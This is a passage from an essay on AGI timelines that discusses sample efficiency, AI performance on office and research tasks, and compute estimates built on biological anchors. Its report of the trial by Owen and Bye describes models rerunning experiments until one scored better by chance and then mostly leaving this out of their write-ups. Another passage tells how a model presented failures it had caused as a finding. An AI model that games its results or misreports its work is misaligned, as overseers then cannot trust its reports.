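The model behind the agents almost certainly trained on far more text than any mathematician could read, so research mathematics at the highest level didn't require learning as efficiently as a person. The proof also makes part of Bouchard's case out of date. In November 2025 she asked why language models, with nearly all written knowledge available to them, had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field.

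Quanta Magazine notes that the result has caused some controversy, and OpenAI discusses concurrent work in its announcement. However much credit other researchers deserve, the agents produced a full proof for a problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

Mathematics suits an inefficient learner unusually well. The equations stay the same while the agents work, and the published literature is large. A wrong attempt does no harm, and a computer can check a finished proof, so thousands of failures don't matter if one attempt succeeds. A company choosing a new chief executive has none of these advantages. We also can't tell from the result how quickly the agents learned. They may have drawn lessons from a few failed attempts, as a good mathematician would, or simply tried far more approaches than people could.

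### The same kind of model in an office

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

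In its account of an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements on a checklist for human staff. It doesn't mean the job is 65% automated, since the unmet requirements may be the hardest and a manager would send the work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

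That was a mistake of judgment, and it is hard to say whether a more efficient learner would have avoided it. The models also did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples, a weakness closer to sample efficiency. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. But the designer may have had months of feedback from colleagues as well as the examples, so this was not a test of learning from equal data.

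These failures don't establish that AGI needs human sample efficiency, because more training may fix them. Hong and colleagues had to remove a basic chart-making task from the test when Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that October round with 65% each, so if the scores are comparable, Fable's successor gained 17 points within weeks. The October round had 11 tasks, all from one organisation (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is a small sample of office work.

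The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, shows a similar trend. It measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project, in fields such as architecture and video animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Agents are improving quickly, but they still fail on about five projects in six.

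Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs. It also makes efficient learning less important, because someone who sets a single task can put everything relevant in the instructions, whereas an employee is expected to remember last year's mistakes and know which clients prefer short emails.

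### Having AI do the research first

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the AI laboratories plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency so that AI can learn jobs too varied for inefficient training. If this works, AGI could need to learn as efficiently as people and still arrive soon, because systems without that ability would have discovered how to build it.

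The plan assumes that a poor learner can do good AI research. Bouchard thinks it can't, because researchers constantly face new problems with little data on each. However, the laboratories can generate data by running experiments, and they need to find a better learning method only once, since every later model can use it. They also have to assume that such a method exists for computers and that they can find it through feasible experiments. Byrnes points out that testing a new learner can take weeks.

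Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could rediscover a recent training method they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on a graphics chip and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human-designed method's gains, but its version made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains from rerunning the same experiment. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

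Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's reasoning called this a way "to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned it, and Sol's left it out. Lean can reject a false proof automatically, but a person had to check these results by hand. Newer models had probably seen the original paper in training and still couldn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult for them.

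This trial covered one problem and had a small budget, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger trial in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing studies, mostly about small language models. The agents were good at catching errors when they could run the code, and some publicly corrected their own claims, but they had few new ideas. That weakness is more serious if sample efficiency requires a new idea than if it requires thousands of careful adjustments to existing methods.

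In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI experiments within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make it much easier to try out ideas but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by contrast, Patel (2026) thinks that systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and that they will lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but that view changed after Patel saw AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

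Much depends on whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research, where experiments are slow and chance affects the results. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50% that before 2029 an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) will produce AI more competent than any human expert. The AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20% and thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before.

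## Why the argument does not yield a firm compute estimate

Forecasters of AGI's arrival often start by estimating how much computation it will take, because chip prices and company budgets are easier to project than discoveries. To convert a childhood's worth of data into FLOP, they have to choose a unit of data, estimate how much computation a learner uses on each unit, decide how far extra computation can replace missing data, and add the computation needed to find the learning algorithm. Defensible choices give results that differ by a factor of many millions.

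### One childhood counted several ways

The most direct way to estimate the compute ignores data and multiplies the rate at which a brain computes by the time a person takes to grow up. Forecasters often take the rate from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. The approach Carlsmith trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Other approaches scale up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, or derive an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

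Cotra assumes that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. The total is then

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's range for the rate widens this estimate to between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. These amounts would be enough with the right software, and a better program might need less. They are also based on the compute needed to run a system, which for machines is usually tiny compared with the compute needed to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Multiplying the rate by the length of a childhood gives a training total only if the machine learns as people do, from a single lifetime of experience.

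A second method uses the rule that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The table shows the results for a brain-sized network, with one parameter for each of 150 trillion synapses, and for a network with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's figure for a leading model. For the last row, we convert the signals that leave a 12-year-old's eyes into tokens by counting every 4 bits, the information in a token of text, as one token.

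| Childhood data | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ parameters | 5 × 10¹² parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁸ words | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10¹¹ tokens from all the senses | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens from the eyes | 5.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The largest estimate is 90 million times the smallest. A factor of 30 comes from the size of the network, and the remaining factor of 3 million comes from what counts as a token.

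The brain-rate estimate matches what the rule gives for a brain-sized network that takes in about one token a second. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by 6 and by the number of synapses gives about 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly one for every second of the 32 years. Counting only words gives one token every five seconds, and Patel's sensory count gives about 100 a second. Nobody knows which rate is closest to what the brain does, or whether the brain processes experience in anything like tokens.

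The rule also assumes that a network uses every parameter for every token. Many large models activate only a small part of the network for each token, which cuts the computation in proportion. It is also unclear whether all of the brain's synapses should count as active, since most are silent at any given moment.

None of these figures is a minimum, because the weak form doesn't specify the size of the learner. Training a small network with 100 million parameters for ten passes over 100 million words would take 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or ten minutes on a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The network would have received a childhood's worth of words but would be nowhere near AGI. To derive a claim about computation from the weak form, its defenders would have to show how large a learner must be to become an AGI on that data.

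### The price of replacing data with computation

If computation could replace data at a fixed rate, forecasters could convert one into the other. In practice the rate changes steeply. We can calculate it from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, starting with a compute-optimal model:

| Data, compared with the starting model | Parameters needed | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
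| One half | 2.4 times as many | 1.2 times as much |
| One quarter | 13 times as many | 3 times as much |
| One eighth | 16,000 times as many | 2,000 times as much |

The first saving is cheap, but the last row is already close to the 8.5-fold limit, which no network can pass at any size.

Training repeatedly on the same data multiplies the compute required. If a brain-sized network used each of 200 million words 256 times, as EfficientZero V2 does with its steps of play, its training would take 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10²³. Nobody knows how much the network would learn from the extra passes, because researchers have tested heavy repetition only on networks thousands of times smaller. Allowing for repetition can therefore raise the compute estimate greatly without any assurance that the result would be an AGI.

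### The cost of finding the algorithm

Published figures for training computation usually cover only a model's final run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run took less computation than GPT-4.5's, but its whole development, including experiments, probably took more. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

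Whether to include the compute used for experiments depends on the question. The 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime leaves out the search that produced the brain, so it should be compared with the final training run alone. A forecast of when a company can afford to build AGI has to include the search too. That search might need only some small experiments if a researcher has the right idea early, or something closer to a rerun of evolution if nobody does.

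### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 report dealt with this uncertainty by combining several estimates, each based on a different biological quantity. It estimated how much computation would be needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, then projected when a developer could afford that much. The lifetime anchor uses the computation one human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and the evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The neural-network anchors start from the brain's rate of computation and use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training data is needed. The genome anchor does the same but limits the model to as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

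| Anchor | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The medians span thirteen powers of ten. The table follows Cotra's draft. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives somewhat different weights for the short and long horizons, and some of its medians are ten times higher or lower.

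The genome anchor comes closest of the six to the idea that evolution supplied a compact recipe for learning. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a model with so few parameters relative to its computation. If they could, training a model that learns video games quickly should have cost only about $2 million, but as of 2020 nobody had managed it despite various attempts. Cotra thought the genome's size was more useful as a hint about how much a model has to learn from very long experience.

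For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time and that the typical one was a tiny worm running at 10⁴ FLOP/s. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Shulman and Bostrom's middle figure for the same history, a year of computing at 10³⁷ FLOP/s, comes to 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times as much. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is closer to Shulman and Bostrom's figure than to the one in Cotra's draft.

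Both calculations count only the computation inside the animals. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that an engineer who reran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Cotra, discussing shorter training tasks, expected an environment to take much less computation than the learner in it. That is plausible for a large model playing chess, but less so for a tiny worm. Simulating how soil, water, food and other worms affect the worm could easily take more than 10⁴ FLOP/s. If the environment took a thousand times as much computation as the animals, the evolution anchor would rise to 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

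Cotra acknowledged other omissions that might make the anchor too low, such as the computation needed to simulate DNA. But an engineer could also use less computation than evolution did, for instance by simulating smaller populations than those in the wild. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms and derives an alternative estimate from thermodynamics.

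Sempere's point also applies to a machine's childhood. A machine can learn from recorded video without a simulated world, but one that learns by acting needs a robot or a simulator. The figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token doesn't include the compute needed to run the simulator.

### Effective horizon length

The three neural-network anchors differ only in what Cotra called effective horizon length. *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of this as how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, each being the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Feedback comes almost at once when a model predicts the next word, but it might take years when a model runs a company.

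The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P⁰·⁸

where F is the model's computation per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, P is the number of parameters, and the last two terms give the number of trials, as for the video-game learner. Cotra's central values are 10¹⁶ for F, ten times the estimate for the brain, and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P. With those, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ trials, and every second of H adds 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

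Cotra considered values of H from one second to 32 years and called H the largest source of uncertainty. The typical value is 32 seconds for the short horizon, about nine hours for the medium and a year for the long. The medians in the table come from whole probability distributions, so they differ somewhat from the results of multiplying out these typical values.

Even with the short horizon, where each trial lasts 32 seconds, the model would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds of experience, or 20 million lifetimes of 32 years. This figure comes from fitting a trend to the data needs of networks in 2020 and extending it to a network larger than a brain. Anyone who thinks that AGI will learn from roughly a childhood's worth of data has to reject that extrapolation, and with it the anchors to which Cotra assigns 65% of her weight.

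A real job mixes skills that give quick feedback with others that don't. A Dota game lasts around twenty minutes, but OpenAI's Dota-playing system trained with a horizon of about two minutes because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy. To show how much the mix matters, Cotra imagined that a share q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the computation needed for training by about 150,000. In 2020 there was no evidence for choosing between those values.

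### Why the lifetime anchor got 5%

Summaries disagree about what the lifetime anchor was before Cotra adjusted it. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* puts it at 10²⁴ FLOP, while Epoch AI's summary presents about 10²⁷ as the result of using the brain's figures. Cotra's draft supports the first figure, with 10²⁴ as the unadjusted product and 10²⁷ as the median after a thousandfold increase for the inefficiency of machines. Cotra then ruled out amounts that companies could already afford, which gave the final figure of 10²⁸.

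That step rests on an argument about markets. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. Cotra reasoned that if a few times that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would already have built it, or at least built something hugely profitable. Cotra therefore gave no probability to amounts below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, compared with 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

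The anchor was also a poor match for how deep networks behave. To meet it, developers would need a model that runs on less than a thousandth of the brain's computation and learns from feedback within seconds, or a brain-sized model that needs far fewer examples than the trend predicts. Cotra saw no good reason to expect either kind of model.

### Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor

Both objections assume that AGI will use something like the deep networks of 2020, not the undiscovered brain-like algorithm that *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* describes. Companies can't buy a training run for an unknown algorithm, however cheap it would be, so the market argument fails. Trends in the data needs of deep networks don't apply to such an algorithm either.

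Byrnes also accuses Cotra of counting the inefficiency of machines twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work. On chips that perform 5 billion operations per joule, that takes 200 kilowatts, or about 10,000 times the 20 watts Byrnes allows for a brain. Multiplying by another thousand, to 200 megawatts, because human devices are usually less efficient than natural ones would count the same inefficiency again.

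Byrnes expects an engineered version to need less computation than a simulated brain. For example, some animals have circuits of neurons that produce a steady rhythm, as in walking or breathing. Simulating 30 such neurons and all their connections takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who knows what the circuit does can replace it with one line of code for a sine wave. On this view, an estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is too high, and training would cost less than $10 million. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days at the speed of AlphaStar's training.

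In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for running an AGI, which would reduce the lifetime figure to 10²³ FLOP. A commenter agreed with the count of signals between neurons but objected that the signals are sparse and that graphics chips process neural circuits very differently from brains. A chip can be rated for enough FLOP/s and still spend most of its time waiting for data.

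The double-counting objection is sound about hardware, but Cotra had other reasons for the thousandfold increase. Existing models needed far more data than people do, and developers might have to use computation to give a machine the expectations that babies are born with. Byrnes avoids the first problem by assuming an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain's. The sine wave example works because engineers understand that circuit, but they don't understand most of the others. The low figure is therefore an estimate of the compute AGI might need after someone has solved the problem that is hard according to the weak form.

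### Training runs beyond 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers passed the unadjusted lifetime figure years ago. Epoch AI notes that Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 940 times the lifetime figure. About half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so another model may have used more.

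Such estimates can be far off when a company doesn't publish details. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives a margin of error of a factor of 3 for the best-documented models and 31 for the most speculative. Even if Astra's estimate were 31 times too high, the model would still have used about 30 lifetimes' worth.

Whether developers have passed 10²⁴ FLOP without reaching AGI is disputed. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that Astra probably marks the start of AGI, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work. The office tests Hong ran are evidence against that view, since even Astra's successor fell short of the standard for an employee.

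If Astra isn't an AGI, 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the methods developers have used. That would refute anyone who expected AGI as soon as computers matched a lifetime's computation, but not Byrnes, who says the algorithm is missing, or defenders of the strong form, who say only that AGI needs at least as much computation as a brain.

If Astra is an AGI, training the first AGI took roughly a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation. This is close to Cotra's adjusted estimate of 10²⁷, before she excluded amounts that were already affordable. But the match would be partly luck, because Cotra was estimating the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. It is still unknown how much computation an AGI would need with only a childhood's worth of data, because nobody has trained such a large model on so little.

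### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, rejected biological anchors altogether in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. In his view, a machine built differently from a brain will use computation differently, so the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount the machine will need. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares such a shift to the one between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when people could.

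*Bio Anchors* reports that Yudkowsky reluctantly offered a rough anchor of his own. He argued that Hans Moravec, who had forecast AI by comparing computers with the brain, went wrong by leaving out the compute needed for training. That amount lies somewhere between the compute used by evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that used in a human childhood, when an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience. New approaches would move AI from the evolutionary end of this range towards the childhood end. With Cotra's unadjusted figures, the range runs from 10²⁴ FLOP for a childhood to 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution, which is too wide to give a date.

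Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method can still limit the plausible dates without picking one. The evolution anchor can serve as an upper bound on computation, because Cotra thought it about 90% likely that that amount or less would be enough. The weak form would need a lower bound. A brain can't supply one, since showing that an amount of computation is enough doesn't show that less would fail.

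### What went wrong with the forecast

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which now, in 2026, looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of the 30% that Cotra assumed. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous early network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a lower rate, partly because the study measured a narrow task that many researchers had tried to improve directly.

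The adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found much slower progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, than on hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet had become an easy task, while improving frontier models was still a hard one.

Smaller errors went in the same direction. In 2025 John Crox compared real data with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who had updated the model in 2023 and brought its median date forward to 2043. Both had expected effective compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the higher rate, the date for AGI in Davidson's model moves to 2030.

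Astra's training illustrates the effect. After six years of progress at 200% a year, one FLOP achieves as much as 729 did in 2020, so Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. At 30% a year, it would have been equivalent to only 4.5 × 10²⁷. The higher figure is about a fifteenth of the short-horizon median. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year from that level, it would reach the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ in about four and a half years.

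*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* moved the date the opposite way, to a median of about 2090. It kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation AI would need, but replaced the assumptions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms with forecasts from a tournament of experienced forecasters. The same anchors can therefore support a date decades earlier or later than Cotra's, depending on assumptions unrelated to the brain.

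Some critics had seen this weakness. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now think most likely.

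The choice of anchor affected the date less than these growth rates did. The retrospective finds that the forecast barely changes if we drop every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. It leaves open whether that reflects a good method or good luck. The corrected date of 2030 fits current opinion, but that doesn't test whether AGI needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and so far only the growth rates have been checked against real data.

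The retrospective argues that recent models have ruled out the shortest horizon. It cites METR, a research organisation that measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. By early 2026, the leading models had gone from tasks that take people a few seconds to tasks that take hours, without becoming AGI. But task length is different from effective horizon length. A model trained mostly to predict the next token gets feedback almost immediately, even if it can later work on a project for a day. Success on long tasks could therefore mean that skills learned with quick feedback carry over to slow work, as the short-horizon anchor assumes.
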